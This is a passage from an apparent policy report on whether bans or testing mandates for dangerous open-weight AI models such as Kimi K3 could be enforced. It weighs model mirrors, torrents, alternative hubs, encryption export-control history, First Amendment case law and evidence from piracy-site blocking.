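MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous open models would be easier to enforce than critics think. In his view, bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these. He compares the critics' usual objection to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", which has not stopped governments from restricting guns effectively.

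His claim is too strong when applied to downloads. Fedasiuk notes that DeepSeek and Qwen models are available from dozens of mirrors and other platforms. A criminal needs only one of these sources and can then make as many copies as they like. The comparison with guns also fails here, because every illegal gun has to be made and delivered separately.

The claim about servers is more plausible for K3, given the hardware it needs. But criminals could rent that hardware outside the United States, and small models don't need a cloud company. MacCarthy accepts part of this objection. He says the real enforcement problem is offshore facilities and users, and that solving it requires international cooperation, particularly with China.

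He is more convincing when he says that a ban would push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. A bank's programmers are unlikely to download a banned model from an unfamiliar site. A ban would also deter some careless or impulsive misuse, since people who would try a model on a whim may not look for a mirror. But organised criminals have the most reason to look for one.

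### Displacement, over-removal and cost

Requiring tests on one hub could push people towards hubs with no safety checks. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative move activity to places where nobody can observe it. His evidence is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used prohibited AI tools. Neither example shows what developers do when a hub requires a test. Gorwa and Veale describe a more direct example, Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer marketplace whose creators designed it in 2023 to make moderation impossible.

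How many developers leave will depend largely on how much trouble the gate causes. Most would notice nothing if it stopped only a few uploads a day. If it regularly delayed harmless models for a month, developers would soon get used to publishing on ModelScope first, and American regulators would lose influence over both safe and dangerous models.

Hubs may also remove too much if they fear penalties. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after a complaint from the music industry. It restored the program after taking legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar complaints. Few hubs could afford that. A testing law could reduce this problem by protecting hubs from penalties if they checked a model's certificate properly, even if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

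Small hubs would struggle to build their own fingerprinting software, so a regulator could run a shared service for them. A hub that didn't want to take part could refuse models above 100 billion parameters. A site like Civitai would have to refuse very few models, because image generators are usually much smaller.

Dependence on one company is harder to avoid. If NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, NVIDIA will own the platform that would enforce testing, publish its own models there and sell the chips that run everyone else's. It has already released more than 500 models on Hugging Face. Delangue has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", and last year he turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA, according to Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*.

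NVIDIA could favour its own models by checking them less carefully, or make the checks slow and unpleasant to turn developers against the law. The certificates would limit its discretion, because outside testers would decide whether a model passes. A regulator could also test the hub by uploading disguised copies of restricted models under invented names and counting how many the hub published.

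## Torrents, mirrors and alternative model hubs

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take back every copy. If Hugging Face removed Kimi K3, users could still get it from the Chinese hub ModelScope or from anyone who had saved the files. Still, removal deters many casual users, and K3 is so large that few people are likely to store and share it. Smaller models are much easier to share, as a 2026 study of image models shows.

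### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, an open language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft wanted to follow its own testing rule and still acted too late to prevent copying. A regulator dealing with a foreign or anonymous developer would normally need much longer to act.

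According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks of open models spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". Its priorities therefore include tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation and ways to make society more resilient to misuse. A developer can publish a corrected version of a model but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot be sure that users will adopt it.

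### How torrents work without a host

A torrent lets people download a file from one another instead of from a company's server. The person who creates it uses software that splits the file into many small pieces and computes a hash of each. When someone opens the torrent's link, their software finds other computers that hold some or all of the pieces, either through a tracker, which is a server that lists them, or through a directory that those computers maintain together. The software downloads different pieces from different computers, checks each piece against its hash, and uploads pieces to others even before its own copy is complete.

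A government therefore has no single host to send a removal order to. It can shut down a tracker or make a website delete the link, but people who have the link can still find members through the shared directory. The torrent stops working only when the members still online no longer have every piece between them.

A few committed people can keep a torrent alive. If n people have complete copies, and each has a probability p of still sharing after a year, the chance that at least one of them is still sharing is:

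P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 percent, the chance is 65 percent with ten people and more than 99 percent with 50. These figures assume that people decide independently. The chance would be lower if a new law frightened most of them into stopping at once.

Some developers have released their own models by torrent, since it saves them the cost of serving every download. Mistral published Mixtral in December 2023 by posting a torrent link on X, several days before it described the model. In March 2024 xAI offered a torrent of the 314-billion-parameter Grok-1. A testing gate at Hugging Face would not have stopped either torrent, so regulators would have had to act against the companies directly.

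### ModelScope, Ollama and other sources

Alibaba launched ModelScope in 2022. It works much like Hugging Face, and programmers can switch between the two fairly easily. Moonshot AI links to both on K3's model card. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists five hubs whose models load through standard software without being rebuilt, including ModelScope and another Chinese hub, OpenCSG.

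Hugging Face has been far larger than its competitors. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports 752,269 models there in July 2024, 5,749 on ModelScope, and about 90,000 on the next 14 hubs combined. These figures are old, and a strict US testing rule would give developers a reason to use the alternatives more.

Alibaba's ModelScope is outside direct American and European control, but it has to obey Chinese law. If the Chinese government required a dangerous-capability test before publication, it could order Alibaba to reject untested models. Western governments also have some leverage over Alibaba, because it sells cloud services abroad. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosts that serve Europeans, wherever they are based. An anonymous archive with no business in Europe would be harder to pressure, and the remaining option would be to block the site.

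Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer. A user can type a short command to download a model from Ollama's registry, a catalogue of ready-to-run files that are usually quantized copies. The user may never visit a model hub or read a model card. Ollama is an American company, so Congress could give it the same duties as Hugging Face. Lawmakers would need to define hubs broadly enough to include registries, or developers could avoid the testing gate by publishing on them.

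### How file size limits sharing

A file's size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For K3 at 4 bits, that is 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The table compares K3 with a model of 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for many home computers.

| | Kimi K3 | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Size at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |
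| Download at 1 gigabit per second | About 3 hours | About 30 seconds |
| Download at 100 megabits per second | About 31 hours | About 5 minutes |
| Copies that fit on a 2-terabyte drive | 1 | 500 |

At the 1.56 terabytes that Willison reported, K3's actual files take about 3.5 hours on the faster connection and 35 on the slower one.

Sharing K3 is harder than downloading it, because many home connections upload slowly. At 20 megabits per second, a person would need about a week to upload one full copy of K3, but less than half an hour to upload the small model. A torrent splits the upload among many people, so 50 people with this connection could together supply K3 at 1 gigabit per second. Each would have to set aside most of a large drive for a model that hardly any of them could run.

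Compression helps only a little. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reduces most of K3's weights to about 2.5 bits each but still takes up 965 gigabytes. QuantTrio asks for donations because "Hugging Face storage is becoming the main bottleneck". It reports no benchmark scores for the compressed version, which may be noticeably worse than the original.

Most people who keep K3 are therefore probably companies, universities and a few enthusiasts with a lot of storage, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model is small enough for thousands of hobbyists to keep. A government would have a better chance of finding most of K3's holders, but it would have to find all of them, because anyone with a copy could start a new torrent.

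### The Monet study of image models

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of how models spread between hubs. It studies text-to-image models that their developers advertise for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict, and calls these models Monets.

The researchers searched eight hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face and ModelScope, for 99 keywords taken from the hubs' own rules. GPT-5 then classified the models from their descriptions. This identified 23,947 Monets, published between October 2022 and May 2026. About three quarters were for sexual or nude images, and 38 percent raised intellectual property problems, with some models in both groups. Two experts checked a sample and found that 88 percent of GPT-5's labels were correct.

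A model counted as a Monet if any of seven hubs restricted the use it was made for, so it may have broken no rule on the hub where the researchers found it. They also counted each version and each copy on another hub separately.

The study found that 9,760 of the Monets, or 40.76 percent, were mirrored from other hubs. A single archive site, which collects models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy, held 8,318 of these, and all of its Monets count as mirrored. On the other seven hubs, only 9 percent were mirrored. The study counts copies separately, so 40.76 percent is the share of entries that are copies. The share of original models that somebody has copied could be quite different.

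Developers also spread their models themselves. Wang and colleagues found 2,093 Monets whose descriptions linked to the same model on another hub.

Of the archive's 8,318 entries, 997 (11.99 percent) had been removed from Civitai. The study's abstract describes this percentage as the share of Monets that remained accessible after a ban on their original platform, but the 997 entries are about 4 percent of all the Monets. Neither percentage measures how often bans fail, because that would also require counting the banned models that no longer exist anywhere.

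Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large number of Civitai models appeared on the archive. April 2025 was the busiest month in the study, and the archive held 62 percent of the Monets created that month. Of those, 79 percent were dated 24 April and had come from Civitai. Civitai itself had almost as many new Monets in May (446) as in April (451).

Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published. The timing makes a connection likely, but so many uploads in one day could also be a bulk import by the archive to save models it expected Civitai to delete. Either way, an announcement of stricter rules seems to have set off copying within a day. A regulator who plans to restrict a popular model should therefore avoid giving much notice.

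Some displaced models also moved to mainstream hubs. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that journalists found about 5,000 deepfake models had moved to Hugging Face after Civitai banned models of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some models stayed available after hubs removed them.

The archive depends heavily on Hugging Face, a company that American authorities can reach. Its instructions call for contributors to store files there, and the researchers traced 3,820 model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, uploaded by just 424 accounts. Four fifths of these repositories had an empty model card or none, which makes them hard for moderators to notice. The researchers recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they remove. Hugging Face could then delete exact copies automatically, though it would need fingerprints to find altered ones.

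### Why large language models may spread differently

Of the 23,947 Monets, 22,806 are LoRA adapters, small files that change how a larger base model behaves. An adapter often takes 200 megabytes or less, so 8,000 of them need about 1.6 terabytes, roughly as much as one copy of K3. An archive that can easily store every banned adapter might not save even a few models the size of K3.

Hobbyists are also more likely to save files they can use. Someone with a gaming computer can use an image adapter the evening they download it, whereas K3 needs data-centre hardware.

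On the other hand, businesses want K3 much more than a banned image adapter. Each company that sells access to K3 either has its own copy or rents capacity from someone who does, and such companies have plenty of storage and fast connections. So although K3 may have far fewer copies than a popular image model, it is unlikely to disappear.

The Monet results probably apply better to small language models, which hobbyists can store and run at home. The large accounts that repackage modified language models already work similarly to the archive's contributors.

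### Which users removal stops

Bengio and colleagues describe removal from hosting platforms as "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", but acknowledge that motivated people can find copies elsewhere. The claim is plausible, but the only source they cite for it is the Hugging Face page of GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful posts. That page has a notice, quoted in The Gradient, that Hugging Face has disabled access, but it does not show how many people then gave up trying to get the model. More than 1,000 users had already downloaded it, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*.

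The effect of removal probably depends on who wants the model and why:

| Who wants the model | Likely effect of removing it from the main hubs |
|---|---|
| A company or public agency | Usually stops them, since their lawyers and security staff would object to an unofficial copy |
| A curious or impulsive person | Often stops them, unless a search quickly turns up a mirror |
| A hobbyist in a file-sharing community | Delays them briefly |
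| An organised criminal group or a government | Almost none |
| Anyone who has already saved the files | None |

The size of the second group could depend on how convenient the mirrors are. An archive with a search box and download buttons is nearly as easy to use as the original hub. The archive in the Monet study showed an average of 23,023 downloads per Monet, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. It mostly links to files on other sites, so it is unclear what its counter measures, but such a site can apparently attract more than a few determined users.

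Stopping casual users reduces some dangers more than others. Many cyberattacks come from people with modest skills who use whatever tools they can easily find, so making a capable model harder to find could prevent some of them. This helps less against biological weapons, because one capable group could cause enormous harm and would be willing to spend a few days looking for the files. Removing a model that can help with such weapons is still worthwhile, but a government should assume that the most dangerous users can get it.

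### Tampered files

People who use unofficial sources also risk downloading an altered file. Some older model formats use pickle, a Python tool for saving data, which can run hidden code when the user loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, avoids the hidden-code risk because it holds only numbers.

Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face for over three months and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. Some stole passwords from the user's browser, and others gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Hugging Face scans its files. The rate may well be higher on sites that don't, but the researchers did not measure it there.

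A safe format does not remove the risk entirely, because many models come with separate code. For example, the loading instructions for QuantTrio's copy of K3 turn on a setting that lets code from the repository run on the user's computer. This is common for models with a new design and reasonable if the user trusts the publisher, but users have no good reason to trust an anonymous mirror.

An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger in the weights, which no malware scanner would find. The user can compare the file's hash with the one the developer published, but that becomes difficult if the developer's page is gone. A torrent's own hashes show only that the download matches what the torrent's creator shared.

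Removing a model from official hubs could therefore expose careless users, and the organisations they work for, to more malware. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a public list of the original files' hashes after a removal. Researchers could then check their copies, and other hosts could recognise the files and refuse them. But criminals could use the list to check their copies too.

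## What encryption controls and anti-piracy enforcement achieved

Governments have tried before to stop people copying files. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to put it online, then dropped much of that requirement in 2000. Film companies have had more success, because blocking many pirate sites at once moved some people to paid services. Neither case suggests that a government could keep a published model from a determined group. American free-speech law may also limit what the US government can try.

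### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies want to read foreign communications, so the US government put strong encryption on its list of munitions and required a licence to export it.

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991 that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software online, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Prosecutors closed the case in early 1996 without charging him, and by then anyone abroad who wanted PGP could get it. The government could not recall the copies even though it knew who had written the program and where he lived, which is more than it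 would know about a pseudonymous uploader.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department for permission to publish an academic paper, two computer programs and a set of instructions in English. The programs filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added a missing part. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for all three items. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and in June the department conceded that he could publish the paper freely.

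In December 1996 President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Its rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the publisher kept foreigners from accessing it. The rules covered code on a disk but exempted the same code in print. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Ohio law professor Peter Junger learned that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software.

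### How the encryption cases ended

In May 1999 a three-judge panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that requires government permission before speaking. American courts are very suspicious of such rules.

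The licensing procedure further weakened the government's case. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the Ninth Circuit considered hardly any limit. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

This victory never became a binding precedent because the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but a judge ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, then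 sent the case back to a lower court because the rules had changed. No appeals court ruling that still stands decided whether the old controls were constitutional.

The Clinton administration announced the looser rules in September 1999 and issued them in January 2000. People could now publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. The lawsuits contributed to this change, as did years of complaints from software companies that they were losing foreign customers. Most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence unless an exception applied.

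While they lasted, the controls had a large effect on companies. American firms sold foreign customers deliberately weakened versions of web browsers and other products. The controls had little effect on anyone willing to download PGP. The weak "export" settings stayed in a lot of web software after the controls ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

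### The exclusion for published material

American export rules generally do not apply to published software or technology, meaning anything available to the public without limits on how people share it further. In the 1990s the government withheld this exclusion from encryption. It could do the same for model weights, but that would invite lawsuits like those Bernstein and Junger brought.

The Biden administration chose to keep the exclusion when it introduced the first export controls on weights in January 2025. The rule created a category called ECCN 4E091 for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Exporters would need a licence for every country, and outside a short list of allies the government would normally refuse. A law firm's article on Mondaq lists three kinds of weights that the category leaves out:

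- published weights;
- the weights of a closed model that someone made by further training a published one, if the extra training stays below 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever is higher;
- the weights of a closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

Because of the last item, a single open release could free many closed models from control. The rule measured a model's strength only by its training compute. If a laboratory in China published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every American closed model trained with fewer would drop out of the category, even if it was far better at hacking. The idea behind the rule is sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one that anyone can download.

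The rule also covered weights produced abroad with certain American chips. A Chinese laboratory that trained a large enough model on NVIDIA hardware would have needed an American licence to send the private weights to a customer in Singapore. On a plain reading, publishing the weights for everyone would have removed that requirement. Gomes writes that lawyers and policy analysts have discussed this loophole since January 2025 without finding a workable way to close it.

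The category would probably not have covered Kimi K3 even before Moonshot published it, since K3's estimated training compute is about a fifth of the threshold. K3's licence sets an extra condition for larger companies that sell access to models, so a lawyer could question whether Moonshot has published it without restrictions. It probably has, because the condition limits how companies use the weights and anyone can still download them.

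The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. But the National Law Review found in July 2026 that the government had never formally repealed it, so Commerce could start enforcing it again without writing a new rule. Commerce planned to replace it by the end of September 2026.

### Why the June 2026 letter worked on a hosted model

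The letter that Commerce sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Anthropic letter covered every foreign person, including the company's foreign employees in the United States.

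Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos on 26 June and ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The National Law Review reports that Mythos nevertheless remained limited to approved American institutions.

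The letter's legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and a bill in Congress would give Commerce the power that the letter relied on. A company with employees in Canada who used Fable sued to have the directive overturned.

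A similar letter about a published model would run into two further problems, one legal and one practical. Commerce relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence. The regulation covers only items subject to the export rules, which published weights generally are not, and nobody seems to have tested whether the law on emerging technologies could cover them. The practical problem is that Anthropic complied by turning off its own servers, and shutting down a developer's servers would not disable downloaded copies of K3.

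The Commerce Department would be in a stronger position before publication. Until Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, for example, they are private technology held by an American company. A letter from the department the day before the release could probably stop it, at least until Meta got to court.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from restricting freedom of speech. Whether it protects publishing model weights depends partly on whether a court sees them as expression, a tool or both. No appeals court appears to have decided this.

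The case for treating weights as a tool rather than speech is that people do not read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) compares a few lines of source code, which any programmer can understand, with billions of numbers, which even an expert cannot. The Bernstein panel offered no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and weights resemble object code more than source code. Rozenshtein also borrows law professor Orin Kerr's argument that padlocks do not all count as speech just because handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

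The other side can answer that experts do learn from weights, even if they need software to read them. The anonymous group that accused Huawei of copying Qwen based its case on a comparison of the two models' weights. Researchers who publish a small model so that others can check their work are also communicating with colleagues, much as Bernstein was. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that the government may need to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

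Rozenshtein accepts some exceptions. A rule that in practice stopped people from using AI models at all might violate the users' rights, just as a ban on selling video games would. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation might also be protected, although he thinks the government could still win that case if its interest was important enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

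For a foreign model, a First Amendment challenge also depends on who brings it. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot probably could not bring one against an American testing rule. But Hugging Face is an American company, and its American users could argue that they have a right to receive what Moonshot publishes.

### DVD software and printable guns

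The closest cases concern files that make a machine do something harmful or illegal. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a small program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley for posting it on his hacker magazine's website. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, accepted that code can be speech when programmers use it to communicate with each other. It still ruled for the studios because the law targeted what DeCSS made a computer do, not any ideas it expressed.

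The studios won in court and Corley had to remove the program, but many other websites had copies, and supporters printed the code on T-shirts. Free software that unlocks DVDs is still easy to find.

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless it stopped publishing them for residents of the state. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on memory cards instead. New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer.

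The Third Circuit dismissed the company's challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on 12 February 2026. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". To decide whether code is covered, judges must consider its type, its purpose, what it expresses, how people use it, and who is communicating with whom. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained any of this for its files, so the court did not decide whether gun files are speech.

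By this test, K3 looks mostly functional. Moonshot publishes it so that people can run it, and machines in a data centre read the weights. The Third Circuit also remarked that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional. The government would surely compare a model that is good at hacking to such software. A university that published weights for other researchers to study would have a better claim to protection, but it would have to show that its particular use was expressive, because the court refused to assume that all code is.

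The decision binds federal courts in only a few states, and the Supreme Court may review it. In August, Defense Distributed asked the Court to hear the case. New Jersey filed its reply on 25 November, and the request was still pending on 2 December, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). Even if the justices agree to hear the case, they may not settle the question about code, because the first issue in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) is whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

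The company's behaviour since then is encouraging for regulators. It resumed publishing in 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses the files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The law has changed whom an identifiable American publisher serves, even though the publisher strongly opposed it. This is not evidence of how the law affects people who already have the files and pass them on.

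### What a testing rule would need to survive in court

The more expressive a court considers weights to be, the more the government has to prove:

| How a court sees publishing weights | What the government must show | Prospects for a testing mandate |
|---|---|---|
| As distributing a tool | A reasonable purpose | Very good |
| As partly expressive, with a rule aimed at what the weights do | An important interest, a real danger, and a rule that directly reduces it without restricting more speech than necessary | Fair, if the evidence is good |
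| As speech that requires a licence | Clear criteria, a short deadline and prompt access to a court | Depends on the procedure |
| As speech banned in advance because of its content | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Poor |

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a rule requiring approval before release, even if the First Amendment applies, as long as the rule has proper procedural safeguards. They think a system for classifying AI research would be much harder to defend because it would directly suppress scientific speech.

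Some current proposals improve on the rules challenged in the encryption cases. The American AI Security Act sets a fixed deadline for the NSA's review, which is much better than the open-ended referral to the president that Bernstein faced. The bill's weaker part is the duty to follow the agency's recommendations. If officials could recommend whatever they thought national security required, the bill would repeat the problem of unlimited discretion. Publishing a fixed limit for each dangerous capability would help prevent that.

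A testing gate at a model hub would have a similar weakness if the model stayed private while the uploader appealed. The Supreme Court has sometimes required the censor to go to court and prove its case, but judges disagree about whether every licensing scheme needs this. A legally safer design would require the regulator to ask a judge for an order within a few days of a failed test, and let the hub publish the model if the regulator missed that deadline.

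Whether enforcement works also affects whether it is legal. Under the middle standard in the table, the government must show that its rule will reduce the harm "in a direct and material way", a phrase the Sixth Circuit quoted in Junger's case. A hub that had to remove K3 could point out that the same files were on ModelScope. The government would then need evidence that removing a file from the main sites changes what people do, and most of that evidence is about piracy.

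### What blocking pirate sites did

British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in several rounds, so researchers can compare blocking one site with blocking many. In a 2020 article, *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, the economists Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang examined the browsing records of British internet users before and after three of these rounds. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

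| Round | Sites blocked | What affected users did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Moved to other pirate sites or hid their location; no more use of legal services |
| 2013 | 19 | Used legal services more |
| 2014 | 53 | Pirated less; used paid legal services 7 to 12 percent more |

Blocking one site failed because users could easily find others by searching, but blocking dozens made piracy inconvenient enough that some people paid instead. An earlier paper by three of the same economists estimated that the 2014 round reduced total piracy among affected users by about 22 percent. That reduction is useful to the film industry, but most of the piracy continued. The method assumes that heavy and light users would otherwise have changed their habits in the same way, which may not be quite true.

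A regulator could apply this to model hubs. Removing an untested model only from Hugging Face would resemble the 2012 round, since users could switch to another hub in minutes. Also removing it from Ollama and the main mirrors on the same day would probably have a larger effect, though nobody has tested this with language models. Image models banned by one hub have appeared on an archive within a day.

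Shutting down file-sharing sites has had mixed results. In January 2012, American authorities closed Megaupload, one of the largest in the world. Danaher and Smith compared film sales in 12 countries, expecting any benefit to be larger where more people had used the site. In *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), they estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the following months.

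The German authorities achieved less by closing kino.to, a popular streaming site, in June 2011. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert tracked its users in *Catch Me If You Can*, published in 2018. Piracy fell by roughly 30 percent for about four weeks and then recovered as new sites appeared, while legal viewing barely increased. The new market was split among more sites, which would have made the next shutdown harder. A government that closed a major model hub might get the same result and also lose a company that had at least responded to its requests.

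Rights holders also send removal notices, and by the end of 2024 they had asked Google to remove more than 10 billion web addresses from its search results. This number measures effort rather than success, since each new copy needs a new notice. Automated notices also contain mistakes. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, examined a sample drawn from 108 million requests and found that about 4 percent targeted the wrong material and more than a quarter raised other legal doubts. Meta's copyright notices against LLaMA used the same method on a far smaller scale.

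More recent figures do not suggest that enforcement has ended piracy. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, up from 130 billion in 2020. MUSO sells its data to the entertainment industry, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Piracy might also have grown faster without enforcement. Blocking has also become more disruptive. In 2025, Spanish internet providers acting under a court order won by the football league LaLiga blocked addresses that pirate streams shared with many unrelated websites, which made those sites unreachable during matches.

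### How far the comparison with piracy holds

The table compares a pirated film with K3 and with an imaginary small model that has dangerous abilities.

| | Pirated film | Kimi K3 | Small dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies needed for serious harm | Very many | Possibly one | Possibly one |
| File size | A few gigabytes | 1.4 terabytes | About 4 gigabytes |
| Hardware | A phone or television | A data-centre system | A home computer |
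| What most users want | Free entertainment | Cheap coding and office work | Private or free use at home |
| Lawful substitute | Paid streaming | Tested models | Tested small models |
| Who gains from enforcement | Film companies | The public and rival developers | The public |

The number of copies makes the biggest difference. A film studio that persuades nine out of ten pirates to pay has won. A government trying to prevent a biological attack could stop nine out of ten malicious users and still fail. If N people want to misuse a model, and enforcement stops each of them with probability s, the chance that at least one gets through is:

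P = 1 − s^N

With 20 such people and a 90 percent chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one gets the weights is 88 percent. Even if enforcement had a 99 percent chance of stopping each, it would be 18 percent. The real figures would probably be higher, because these users have the strongest reasons to look for another copy. But getting the weights is only one step towards an attack, and most people who got them would still fail at a later step.

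Cyberattacks resemble piracy more than biological weapons do, because removing a model can prevent some attacks by less skilled criminals even if others find a copy. A regulator might therefore have good reason to remove a model that is dangerous mainly for hacking. If the main danger is biological weapons, it should put more weight on preventing the release.

Site blocking succeeded partly because Netflix offered pirates nearly the same thing at a modest price. Most of K3's users also have good alternatives. For example, a company that wants cheap help with programming can choose a tested model. But a criminal who wants a model without refusals cannot get the same service from a company that monitors its customers. Enforcement would therefore most easily move lawful users, who matter least for preventing an attack. It would still reduce the income and influence a developer gets from ignoring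 the rules.

Film companies pay for much of their own enforcement, including searching for copies, sending notices and hiring lawyers, because they lose money on each lost sale. Nobody has the same reason to search for copies of K3. Moonshot wants people to use it, and the future victims of an attack don't know that they will be harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if K3 disappeared, so they might report untested copies, but a regulator would have to guard against complaints meant only to hurt a competitor. A public body with its own budget would have to do most of the searching.

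Enforcement is easier for at least the largest models because of their size and the hardware they need. Anyone who wants to run K3 has to buy or rent data-centre hardware, whereas pirated films play on an ordinary television. The piracy evidence comes from files that anyone can store and play, so it applies best to small models.

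## Cloud providers that run large open models

Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most people use it through a company that runs it for them. A government could order such companies to refuse untested models, and those that sell access to K3 by name could easily comply. Companies that rent out bare machines would find it much harder, because they usually can't see what their customers run. The United States tightened its control of rented chips in November 2026, but the rule limits Chinese developers' computing power and does not restrict the use of their models.

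### The hardware K3 needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the processor chips. At exactly 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H200, a common NVIDIA data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9, so at least 10 chips

The released files take up about 1,560 gigabytes, because the 4-bit format adds a shared scaling factor for each small block of weights and Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision. The weights alone therefore need 12 H200s.

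Moonshot AI's model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Its standard H200 set-up in vLLM, a free program for running language models on servers, uses two servers with eight chips each, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for working memory. NVIDIA's guide to serving the model specifies 32 H200s. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model only just fits on one server with eight of the newer B300 chips.

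By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, with 1 trillion parameters, runs on a single server with eight H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*.

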